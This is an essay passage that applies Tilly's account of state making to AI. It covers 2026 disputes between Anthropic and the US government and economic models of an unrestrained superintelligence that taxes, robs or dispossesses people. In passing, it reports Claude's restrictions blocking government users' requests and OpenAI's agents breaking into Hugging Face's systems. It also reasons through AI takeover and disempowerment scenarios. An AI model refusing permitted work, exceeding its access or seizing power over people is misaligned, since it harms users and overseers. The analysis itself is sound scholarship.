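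The other law, passed in 2018, covers manipulation by "any person." Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld Anthropic's exclusion under this law on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform. In their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

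The courts also gave different weight to similar facts. Lin discussed one refusal in detail, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit was more willing to let the Pentagon act on its doubts.

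Both decisions can be partly right, because they concern different measures. Together they let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but not order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

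### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by turning both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its product back.

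In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It had also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging how serious a safeguard failure is.

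Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had provoked the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release." If the company had been using fear to obtain helpful regulation, as Sacks alleged, the first result was an order that took its own best models off the market. The agreement that followed could suit Anthropic better, because standards written by four large companies may be expensive for small ones to meet. That was one of Singh's worries about Project Glasswing.

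The June order fits the term "state making" better than the Pentagon dispute does. In April, the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. A government that wants to control the main means of force in its territory has reason to watch those exploits closely, whoever owns them.

Even so, regulation explains most of what happened. Governments have long restricted exports of dangerous technology, as the United States tried to do with encryption software in the 1990s. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to the lack of a clear and transparent legal process, and to an order that covered its models but not others it considered equally able to find the same flaws. The government did not seize the models, and testing them before release is more like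 how states regulate new medicines than how the Tudors razed the great lords' castles.

### Public shares in AI companies

In June 2026 American politicians were also discussing whether the public should own part of the AI companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) describes the main proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the government a 50% stake in the companies. That stake in Anthropic would be worth about $480 billion at its May valuation of $965 billion. Sanders wanted a public fund to share the profits and the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans.

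President Trump spoke more vaguely of a "partnership." Officials had held early talks with executives about companies voluntarily handing over shares, possibly to pay dividends to every household. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. Sacks opposed public ownership because he feared a government with its own AI would use it to watch people and control what they read. He joked that he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had scared the public.

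Taking half of a company by law would be extraction in the everyday sense, but not in Tilly's if the money went to households as dividends. The Bank of England's cheap loan of 1709, which earned it a longer charter, is a closer precedent for giving up shares voluntarily. The talks Ma described involved no such favour, though a company that gives away shares may well hope for one.

If the government owned shares, it would also bear part of any losses its regulations caused the company's owners. If the June order had cost Anthropic's owners $1 billion, a government that owned half the company would have lost $500 million, and might have thought longer before issuing the order.

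## What the account predicts about an actor that gains control of AI

Part-ownership may restrain a powerful actor. The historical cases suggest four other restraints: armed rivals, subjects who can leave, a long time horizon, and dependence on the subjects' money, labour or consent. The entries in the table are rough judgements, because most protectors treated some groups much better than others.

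| Protector | Armed rivals | Could subjects leave? | What it needed from them | Horizon | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice after 1323 | Other trading powers | Merchants more easily than weavers | Cargoes, crews, taxes | Long | Hereditary nobles |
| Holland in the 1600s | Spain, later England and France | Savers could lend abroad | Loans and excises | Long | City elites who held the debt |
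| Russia under Peter the Great | Sweden and others | Serfs could not, legally | Recruits, poll tax, landlords' help | Long | The tsar |
| Prussia in the 1700s | Larger monarchies | Some fled the recruiters | Soldiers, excises, landlords' help | Long | The king |
| Britain after 1688 | France | Lenders could refuse to lend, but beer drinkers paid | Loans, and taxes that Parliament voted | Long | Crown, landowners and lenders |
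| Salvadoran gangs after 2016 | Fewer clashes because of the pact | Shops could not choose their gang | Cash | Uncertain | Gang members |
| Medellín's combos | Other combos and the state | Residents could turn to the state | Fees, and silence about drug sales | Uncertain | Combo members |
| The FDLR in Basile | Few until the army came in 2009 | Some villagers could move | Household taxes | Years, then months | Fighters from outside |

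The evidence is clearest for the effect of a long horizon. In Basile, the fighters and the villagers stayed the same, but the FDLR looted the villages once it could no longer expect to tax them. Still, a long horizon may secure very little. The tsars expected their heirs to rule for generations, yet they conscripted peasants for life.

Rulers also showed restraint towards people who could withhold something they needed. Lenders in Holland and Britain could refuse the next loan, so they were repaid reliably. People who bought taxed beer had much less leverage and got much less from their rulers. A ruler's need was not enough by itself to produce restraint, since Paraguay's dictator desperately needed his subjects and conceded nothing to them.

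Competition between those in power and the ability to leave are less reliable protections. Competition between gangs in El Salvador kept extortion lower but killed thousands of people, and competition between kings was why they taxed so heavily. When Russian peasants left for better terms elsewhere, the government made leaving illegal. Ownership protected the owners but not the people of the Banda Islands.

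### Five predictions

Tilly did not write about AI. The predictions below are inferences from his account, applied to a government or company that is consolidating control of the most capable AI systems.

| Prediction | Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It acts to beat rivals and need not intend a lasting order | It fears that a rival will get there first | It follows a plan for a new order, or keeps expanding its control after its rivals have given up |
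| It buys or absorbs internal rivals as well as suppressing them | They have skills or equipment it cannot quickly replace | It destroys rivals that it needed and could have bought |
| It has reason to overstate threats | Outsiders cannot check them, and fear brings it money or power | Independent tests keep confirming its warnings, or it gains more by playing dangers down |
| It builds whatever apparatus its costs require | Collecting revenue or securing obedience is expensive | Its offices stay small where these jobs are hard, or grow where AI has made them cheap |
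| It concedes rights only while it depends on others | Those others can withhold something it needs | It extends rights to people who can neither help nor harm it |

Some technology entrepreneurs openly plan a new political order, which is evidence against the first prediction. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) describes "network-states", territories that companies or their founders would govern. In 2021 Nevada's governor proposed letting technology companies set their own taxes and run their own courts if they bought 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion, but soon backed down. Tilly's kings are a poor guide to people with such plans, though nobody has shown that these people are the most likely to control advanced AI.

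Beating one rival may also cause the others to unite. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon succeeded while they moved faster than their opponents could unite. By this reasoning, one company or country is much less likely to dominate if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years than if it is sudden.

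The second prediction has a precedent in European kings' practice of buying off lords with offices and tax exemptions. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes a possible modern counterpart, in which lightly regulated AI companies buy up firms in industries such as energy and logistics, and governments worried about security then draw the enlarged companies into the security state. The paper presents this as an extreme scenario rather than a forecast. Parts of it are already visible. Atal and colleagues point to the American subsidies that Intel embraced and the defence work that OpenAI seeks. In 2026 the US government both punished Anthropic and sought its help, which fits the mixed methods Tilly described.

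It isn't always clear whether a state is absorbing an AI company or the reverse. Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other. A government that comes to rely on one company's models may resemble a king in debt to his bankers more than a king who has subdued a lord.

The third prediction, based on Tilly's view that governments commonly stir up or invent threats of war, is that an actor that controls AI is likely to exaggerate threats only where it benefits from fear. AI developers know things about their systems that outsiders can't easily check. Singh and Reuel note that OpenAI kept the size, hardware and training method of GPT-4 secret. Such secrecy makes it easier to exaggerate threats, but also to understate them. A company may prefer to understate them, because fear can drive away customers and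 bring regulation. Singh and Reuel list hiding AI's risks from the public among the ways a government might help its own AI companies.

A proposed tax on AI illustrates the fourth. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want AI researchers to prioritize studying a tax on the tokens that a model reads and writes. The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens and report the tax. A 10 percent tax on a customer's $1,000 bill would raise $100. Models that people run on their own machines would be easy to hide, as gold is. But a few large data centres would be easy to watch, like the entrance to the Baltic or a roadblock that sacks of coltan must pass. A government that lived on taxes from data centres might therefore need few tax officials, though it would probably want many guards.

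### If AI replaces taxpayers, soldiers and officials

The fifth prediction matters most to ordinary people. In Tilly's account, they won rights because rulers needed their taxes and military service and could not get them without a struggle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites his 1990 book and argues that AI could end that need.

They describe three ways governments now depend on people. Citizens' work supplies tax revenue, so a government gains from educating them. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Judges and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI systems did most of this work, elections could continue while politicians lost many of their other reasons to care what voters wanted. No one would have to plan this, because a country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind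 one that replaced them.

A formula that Irwin and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood shows how far the tax link could weaken. The most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national output, is

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how sensitive the taxable labour base is. Take ε as 0.5. If workers receive 60 percent of income, as they have in the United States for about a century, the maximum is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46 percent of output. If they receive 10 percent, it is 0.1 ÷ 1.05, or 9.5 percent. The government could make up the difference by taxing AI companies, but it would then have much less reason to care whether most people could find work.

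Drago and Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, and add a military example from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot riders could fight with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed rulers to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell. With an army of machines, a ruler could again need to keep only a few people loyal.

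Drago and Laine's main comparison is with countries that live on oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to only 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who attribute generous welfare in such countries to credible threats of revolt. So a ruler who does not need people's taxes may still have to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove much of that fear too.

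Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine. It was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They think the curse will be taking hold when other governments' revenues look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. That test would count Norway as already cursed, so the share of revenue is better read as a measure of how exposed a country is. A reader also objected that Norway and the Congo, another of the examples, differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

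Both works may also overstate how independent a ruler with AI would be. The ruler would still need chips, electricity and the people who control the models. The historical cases suggest that those suppliers would win concessions, as lenders did in Holland, while everyone else lost influence. Rulers would then still bargain, but with far fewer people. Neither work makes this inference central.

### Thompson's argument for restraint

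Economists have long studied what restrains a ruler whom nobody can punish. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) applies their answers to an AI far stronger than any government. The AI's objective in the model gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. It buys if people can punish theft and would lose less by doing so than they would from the theft. Thompson then assumes that people cannot punish the AI and considers three other restraints.

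The first is competition. Several superintelligences each control an area, and people can move some of their production to another. If the local one takes everything, they leave for good. Let S be what it gains in the year it takes everything, s its yearly gain after that, and T its yearly gain from taking a moderate share. The weight it gives to next year's income compared with this year's is δ, which lies between 0 and 1. It takes the moderate share if

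δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, s = 20 and T = 60, δ must be at least 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5, so a system holds back if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's.

This protection depends on a rival that takes less and on people's freedom to reach it. Thompson recognizes that the superintelligences might collude, as the Salvadoran gangs did. A local ruler could also close the border, as Russia in effect did to its peasants, and this would probably be easy for a ruler far stronger than any government.

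In the second extension, people cannot leave. The formula stays the same, but if the ruler takes everything, its later income falls because people stop producing what they expect to lose. The ruler has what Olson called an encompassing interest, so a patient ruler taxes people and leaves them enough to keep working. It might also bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage them to produce more. Thompson expects a digital system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, as some safety researchers propose, could backfire.

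A system that cannot die of old age may still expect to lose power. Suppose it values next year's income at 99 percent of this year's but has only a 40 percent chance of still being in control. Its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.4, which is below the 0.5 needed for it to refrain from stealing, so it steals. The FDLR was in much the same position after the army arrived. Rivals therefore discourage theft by giving people somewhere to flee, but also encourage it by shortening the ruler's time horizon.

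Thompson accepts that a ruler restrained in the way this extension describes might still enslave people, and argues that the ruler would feed and educate them and treat their illnesses if that raised their output.

In the third extension, the superintelligence has no long-term stake. It has only one chance to take anything, so it will steal any surplus it finds. People respond by producing only enough for themselves. If the superintelligence wants them to produce more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapted this extension from the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

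The system pays people if β is at least I ÷ E, where β is its discount factor over the delay, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and E is what it gets by trading with them. If I is 40 and E is 50, the system pays them when β is at least 0.8 and ignores them when β is lower.

Thompson writes that people are worse off in the third extension than under a ler with an encompassing interest. The model's payoffs do not obviously support this, because people in the extension either trade, which is their best outcome, or keep what they produce, while under the taxing ruler they always lose something. The extension looks this favourable because the superintelligence in it cannot force people to work. Serfdom and slavery existed largely to stop workers from withholding their labour.

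### When human output hardly matters

All three extensions assume that the ruler wants what people produce. Thompson bases this assumption on comparative advantage. Even an AI system that is better than people at everything might leave zinc mining to them, because its computing power is more valuable when used on harder problems.

A small human economy does not by itself weaken the restraint. If S, s and T are all a million times smaller, δ still has to be at least 0.5. The income is tiny, but the ruler has no reason to destroy it if keeping it costs nothing.

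It does cost something, however, because people use land, water and electricity. Thompson's model leaves this out, but it is easy to add. Suppose the ruler could earn R a year by putting those resources to its own use after taking everything. The condition becomes

δ × (S − s − R) ≥ S − T

| Yearly value of the resources to the ruler (R) | Lowest δ at which it still taxes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
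| 20 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.80 |
| 40 or more | None |

When R is 40, a ruler that dispossesses people earns 20 + 40 = 60 a year afterward, the same as it would earn by taxing them, and it also gains 100 instead of 60 in the first year. When R is above 40, a more patient ruler has more reason to dispossess people, because it gives more weight to the extra income it would earn every year afterward.

R would probably rise as AI improved, since better systems could do more with the same land and power, but human output might not keep up. Carvalho argues that people competing with AI may stop learning difficult skills, until it is cheaper to replace them even in the work where they had a comparative advantage.

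Payment in advance fails for a similar reason. If ignoring people is worth 49 to the ruler and trading with them is worth 50, the ruler's patience, β, must be at least 0.98 for a deal to hold. If ignoring them is worth more than trading, the ruler won't make a deal, however patient it is. People the ruler ignores are safe only while it does not want their land.

Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He argues that people might pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm were greater. But a strong wish to pay does not give them anything a self-sufficient system wants.

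So the model supports a narrower conclusion than Thompson draws. A long horizon or trade on credit can restrain a hostile ruler that has no better use for the resources people live on. This may describe an early period in which AI still needs human labour, but the model gives little reassurance about a later period in which it doesn't.

A government or company would differ from Thompson's superintelligence because people would run it, at least at first. They might obey the law or care about their fellow citizens, much as Congo's village militias seem to have cared about their neighbours. Citizens who owned part of the AI companies could also receive income even if nobody needed their work, but their shares would be worth little unless courts enforced their rights as owners. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when people live on payments from the state, the state gains power over them.

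### Reading the future from Europe's past

Tilly cautioned against forecasts of this kind. He wrote his essay partly out of concern about the growing power of armies in poor countries, but he thought that people could "in no simple sense" read those countries' futures from Europe's past. He hoped studying Europe would expose false comparisons and so show what was different about the present.

European rulers came to depend more on their subjects as their armies grew, and many of the rights ordinary people won came late. By contrast, an actor building powerful AI probably depends on people most at the beginning, when it needs engineers, investors and customers, and less as AI takes over the work. If so, people should bargain early. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible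 only if people work on them before AI begins to improve explosively.

An actor that gains control of AI may not keep its early promises. In 1653, Brandenburg's Estates granted the Elector money that helped him later tax without their consent. The English Parliament did better by granting William money for short periods, because he had to keep coming back for more.

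## Can a protector that creates the danger have legitimate authority?

Brandenburg's people kept paying taxes that their Estates had never granted, because the Elector's soldiers enforced them. Whether such a ruler is legitimate depends on which sense of the word is meant. A power is legitimate in the descriptive sense if other power-holders or its own subjects accept it, and in the moral sense if it has a right to rule.

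### Backing from other power-holders

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe defined legitimacy descriptively, as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a given authority's decisions. Suppose a tax collector takes a peasant's cow. The collector has legitimate authority in this sense if the judge, the sheriff and the neighbouring lord are likely to uphold the seizure rather than treat it as theft and have the cow returned, whatever the peasant thinks of the tax.

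Tilly relied on this "agreeably cynical" treatment to explain how racketeer governments gain authority. He added that other authorities are more likely to back a power that controls substantial force, because they fear retaliation and want stable surroundings. Their backing then makes that force harder to resist.

A ruler can also lose legitimacy when other authorities stop backing him. In November 1688 James II had a larger army than William of Orange, but several of his senior officers changed sides and he fled. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one court refused to confirm the government's decision and another confirmed a similar decision under a different law. By Stinchcombe's definition, the Pentagon had legitimacy only to the extent that the judges backed it.

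### Why people pay when nobody is at the door

Many people pay their taxes without a visit from the collector, and backing from judges and generals does not explain why. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, argued that people comply more readily with a government that keeps its promises, makes decisions through a process they consider fair, and punishes those who don't comply. She calls compliance "quasi-voluntary" when the law requires it but people act out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation.

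In Levi's scheme, people who neither trust a government nor think it legitimate comply only under coercion. People who trust it but don't think it legitimate comply if they believe it will make others comply too. Only people who both trust it and think it legitimate will comply without coercion or the assurance that others will. The same applies to companies. A developer may accept government testing of its models if it expects its rivals to face the same tests, and Anthropic complained that the June export order left out models it considered comparable.

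Levi's Canadian example shows why good administration may not be enough. During the world wars, English speakers volunteered in large numbers and French speakers resisted. French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they worried about receiving orders only in English. They also believed the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded. Better schools and bilingual officers would have addressed the first two complaints but not the third, which was about whether the government could justify conscription.

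For this reason Levi doubts that supplying security can make a government legitimate, even in the descriptive sense. She thinks people who obey only in exchange for services will stop if they see others getting away without paying. Medellín's combos fit this quite well, since many residents accepted them but most businesses did not pay their fees.

The evidence is limited. Levi's study of African countries with Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler surveyed people about their willingness to pay taxes but had no record of what they paid. Other research she cites found that trust depends more on what people expected than on what they got, so people in badly served rural areas sometimes trust the government more than people in better-served ones do. Acceptance is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has a right to rule, since people who expect only robbery may be grateful to a bandit who takes half.

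### Promises made in fear

Thomas Hobbes accepted the authority of conquerors more readily than most philosophers have. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a promise of obedience is binding even when people make it out of fear of the man who receives it. People who set up a government by agreement also act out of fear, though of one another, so if fear cancelled promises, he reasoned, no government would have authority.

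Hobbes thought a conqueror gains the right to rule only when a defeated man promises obedience in return for his life and the conqueror trusts him to go free. A captive in chains owes nothing and may justly kill his captor. So a villager in Basile who submitted to the FDLR and worked his fields freely would have owed it obedience. His duty would have ended when the army drove the fighters out in 2009, because Hobbes thought the duty to obey lasted only as long as the ruler could protect his subjects.

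One practical argument for this view is that if surrender never binds anyone, a victor has less reason to accept it and more reason to kill his prisoners. Hobbes also thought that almost any government was better than civil war, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. But his comparison leaves out who caused the fear. A drowning man who promises a boatman £100 for a rescue is afraid whether or not the boatman pushed him into the water. Most people would hold him to his promise only if the boatman hadn't pushed him. Enforcing the promise in both cases would also give boatmen a reason to push people in.

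A generation later, John Locke used a similar example. He argued that a robber who forces a man at knifepoint to sign away his estate gains no title to it, and that an unjust conqueror gains no title either. Locke also saw no reason for people who feared one another to give one man unlimited power. He compared them to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe "to be devoured by lions."

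Locke granted that absolute monarchs provided laws and judges for quarrels between their subjects. But he pointed out that any owner stops his working animals from hurting each other, because he profits from their labour. Three centuries later, Olson called a similar motive an encompassing interest. Locke thought this motive gave the monarch no authority. He held that a ruler had authority only if the people had consented and a subject could appeal to someone against him.

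Consent is the weak point of this theory. Few people have ever agreed to their government, so Locke argued that anyone who lives in a country and enjoys its protection consents tacitly. David Hume objected in 1748 that this was like saying a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Hardly any government passes Locke's test unless tacit consent counts, but counting it would also let a conqueror pass by staying in power long enough.

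### Private protectors and the people they disarm

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) tried to show that a state could gain authority without everyone's consent. He imagined people with no government who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate because customers of weaker agencies do badly in disputes with its clients. A few independents refuse to join and go on punishing wrongs themselves. The dominant agency may stop them from using unreliable methods on its clients, but this leaves them less able to defend themselves, so it owes them compensation.

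The cheapest way to compensate independents is usually to protect them. If a basic policy costs 100 a year and an independent used to spend 60 on defending himself, the agency has to cover the other 40. The agency then protects everyone in the territory and allows no one else to use force without its permission, so Nozick considered it a minimal state.

In *Reason* magazine's review of Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, the hard case is an independent whose methods only *risk* violating a client's rights. If a protection agency may forbid any risk, it can disarm nearly everybody, but if it must wait for an actual violation, it is still just the largest armed company in the area. Nozick's answer depends on a theory of risk that he only partly worked out.

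The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard objected, in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, that no existing state began the way Nozick describes. European history supports him. The Tudors razed the great lords' castles because the lords were rivals, and would have done so even if the lords' methods had been careful. Nozick's story therefore explains how a state could have authority, but it cannot justify a state that formed differently.

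Nozick also asked whether a buyer would be worse off if the seller had never had anything to do with him, a test that is easier to apply to real protectors. The Sicilian livestock seller, who is the buyer of protection here, would be worse off, because without the mafioso's guarantee he could not sell to the butcher. Someone who pays a gang not to burn down his shop would not be. Nozick allowed a man to charge for giving up something he really wanted to do, but only as much as he lost by giving it up. Someone who makes a threat just to be paid for not carrying it out may therefore charge nothing, because he gives up nothing he wanted to do.

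The philosopher Michael Huemer went further in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) and denied that a state may do anything that would be wrong for a private person. He imagined a man who catches vandals, locks them in his basement, and then demands that his neighbours pay him for the service or be locked up too. The neighbours would call this extortion even though the vandals are real. Huemer concluded that consent, democracy and good consequences all fail to give governments a special exemption. He did allow force in emergencies. Someone in a sinking lifeboat may force the other passengers to bail, but he may not order them about in other ways.

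Huemer's basement example works well against a protector who appoints himself. It is less convincing against a government with courts, because the neighbours are alarmed partly because nobody can check whether the man has caught the right people. A public trial with a right of appeal addresses that worry. Huemer could still ask what gives the court authority over people who never agreed to it, and Locke's idea of tacit consent is a weak answer.

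### Acceptance that the ruler produced

In essays collected after his death as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Bernard Williams wrote that the first task of politics is to secure order and safety. He did not think that authority had to begin with consent, but he held that a state that provides order and safety still owes each person it coerces a justification that makes sense to them. He added that people's acceptance does not count if the state produced it by coercion.

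This rule needs a limit, because every state runs schools or ceremonies that teach people to respect it. If acceptance influenced in this way never counted, no government could be legitimate. One possible test is whether people would still accept the ruler if they understood how they came to accept him. A subject would probably change his mind if he learned that the king had staged the attacks he protects people from, but might not if he learned that his schoolbooks flattered the king.

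Survey answers can also give a rough idea of how much fear influences what people say. Villagers in North Kivu accepted their own militias far more often than outside armed groups. The presence of armed men evidently did not always produce acceptance, so the favourable answers about the militias deserve some weight.

Iris Marion Young was concerned with what protectors demand in return, even when the danger is real. In *Feminist Reactions to the Contemporary Security Regime* (2003), she compared the United States after September 11, 2001, to a household in which the husband guards his wife and children and expects obedience. The arrangement looks loving, but the people he protects lose their say in decisions. Young argued that citizens who accept this bargain from their government live in an oppressive protection racket. She also warned feminists against taking the same protective stance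 towards women in countries they considered less developed.

Young used "racket" more broadly than Tilly did, since al-Qaeda was a real enemy and the American government did not control it. Her objection also needs some qualification, because protection often requires obedience. A city can't evacuate before a flood if everyone first debates the route. A protector who wants people to stop criticizing him is much harder to defend. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had done something like this in 2026, when it punished Anthropic for public criticism.

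### Four ways to be responsible for a danger

A protector may invent the danger. Historians generally believe that in 1788 Gustav III of Sweden dressed some of his own soldiers as Russians and had them fire on a Swedish border post. The constitution required his parliament's consent for an offensive war but not for a defensive one. David Sacks similarly accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering, though tests of its model's ability to write exploits are evidence against that charge.

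A protector may also have caused a real danger itself. Frederick II's subjects paid for defence against armies that his invasions had provoked. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the danger likewise came from the developer's product. Frederick meant to start a war, whereas nobody has shown that OpenAI intended the break-in. Both would owe something for the damage, but an accident becomes a racket only if the company then charges people for protection from that danger.

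In an arms race, the fault is shared. Britain and Germany each built battleships before 1914 partly because the other did, and AI companies now give a similar reason for building their models. Suppose two countries each spend 20 a year on an army, and either would lose 50 if it disarmed alone. While its neighbour stays armed, each country is 30 better off with an army, but both are 20 worse off than if neither had one. So each government passes Nozick's test when its subjects consider it alone, although the two together have created the whole cost. The excuse that rivals would go ahead anyway fails once a rival offers to halt and the protector refuses.

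Finally, a protector may profit from a danger that would exist without it. The tsars, who built forts against Crimean slave raiders, are an example. So is a security firm that sells software scans to companies worried about someone else's downloadable AI model.

None of the six philosophers discussed this list, so the table shows what their arguments seem to imply.

| | Invented | Caused by the protector | Shared race | Would exist anyway |
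|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Subjects must obey, since the sovereign judges what threatens them | They must obey once they have submitted | They must obey | They must obey |
| Locke | Gives no right to rule | Gives no right, and an aggressor owes damages | Gives no right without consent and a way to appeal | Gives no right without consent and a way to appeal |
| Nozick | Protector may charge nothing | Protector may charge nothing and owes compensation | Each protector may charge, judged alone | Protector may charge, but must compensate people it disarms |
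| Williams | Acceptance based on the lie does not count | Acceptance from fear of the protector does not count | Acceptance counts if people know their own side's part | Acceptance can count |
| Huemer | No right to use force | Only what an emergency requires, and the protector owes repair | Only what an emergency requires | Only what an emergency requires |
| Young | Wrong if it demands obedience | Wrong if it demands obedience | Wrong if it demands obedience | Wrong if it demands obedience |

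For Hobbes and Young, it makes little difference who created the danger. Hobbes asks whether people submitted and are safe, and Young asks what they gave up. Who created the danger does matter to the other four, who would all treat Frederick differently from a tsar defending his frontier.

Real protectors often fit more than one category. Anthropic was taking part in a race, but it also probably brought the danger forward by some months, and it is responsible for any harm its model caused in that time. Everyone in the race shares responsibility for later harm.

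### Whether a bad beginning can be cured

Almost no state would have legitimate authority today if bad origins ruled it out permanently. Locke thought a government imposed by conquest could become legitimate through later consent. He wrote that the descendants of a conquered people may throw off the government imposed on them until their rulers give them one they freely choose. Consent is free only if people can refuse without the protector becoming a threat to them. The FDLR would have failed this test. What its fighters did after they lost the taxes in 2009 suggests that they would not have gone home quietly if Basile's villagers had voted in 2008 to stop paying.

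Accountability can partly substitute for consent. A ruler whom subjects can sue, vote out or refuse money has to keep justifying his rule, however his family came to power. But accountability helps only the people who can use it. Parliament's control of taxes restrained British kings in their dealings with landowners and lenders. It did nothing for the enslaved people of Jamaica, so in 1760 having a Parliament did not strengthen Britain's claim to rule them.

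Charging a fair price doesn't give a protector the right to collect payment for removing a danger he created. Suppose he creates a danger that would cost a household 30 a year, then removes it for 10. The household is 20 better off than if it refused to pay, as the protector may truthfully advertise, but still 10 worse off than before he arrived. Low fees can make one racketeer better than another, and that difference matters a great deal to the people who pay them.

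Locke argued that even a conqueror with a just cause may take only enough to cover his losses. He put the destruction in a war at a year or two of a country's harvests, and very rarely as much as five. Land is worth far more because it keeps producing for ever. At 5 percent interest, land that yields 1 a year is worth 20, so five years' produce would pay for at most a quarter of it. If a wronged victor cannot take a country as compensation, an aggressor certainly cannot gain a claim to one by paying the damages he owes.

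Reparation should also go to those who suffered the harm. Anthropic mostly chose which organizations received its free credits. That was reasonable for a gift but would have been odd as compensation, because people who owe damages do not usually get to choose which victims to pay.

### A duty to protect without a right to rule

A factory owner who spills poison into a river has to help clean it up, but this doesn't give him a right to govern the town downstream. His duty comes from the harm he did, and a right to give orders would need a different basis. Of the six philosophers, only Hobbes would let the owner gain authority from the spill, by getting the frightened townspeople to promise him obedience. The example of the boatman who pushes people into the water is a good reason to reject Hobbes's view.

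The two are harder to separate when protection requires power over others. The factory owner may need to close a road or enter people's gardens. In an emergency, he may do what any capable person may do, like the passenger in Huemer's lifeboat example. Otherwise, he should get the council's permission, work under its inspectors and pay the bill. Similarly, an AI developer may understand its own model better than any official does, so it makes sense to require its help with the defence. But that expertise does little to justify letting the developer decide how much defence everyone needs, because it can profit from the decision.

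All this assumes that somebody can overrule the protector. In 2026 the government could take Anthropic's models off the market, and Anthropic could challenge the government in court. Basile's villagers had no one to appeal to against the FDLR. Its fighters owed it to the villagers not to attack them, and could have done that without taxing anyone.
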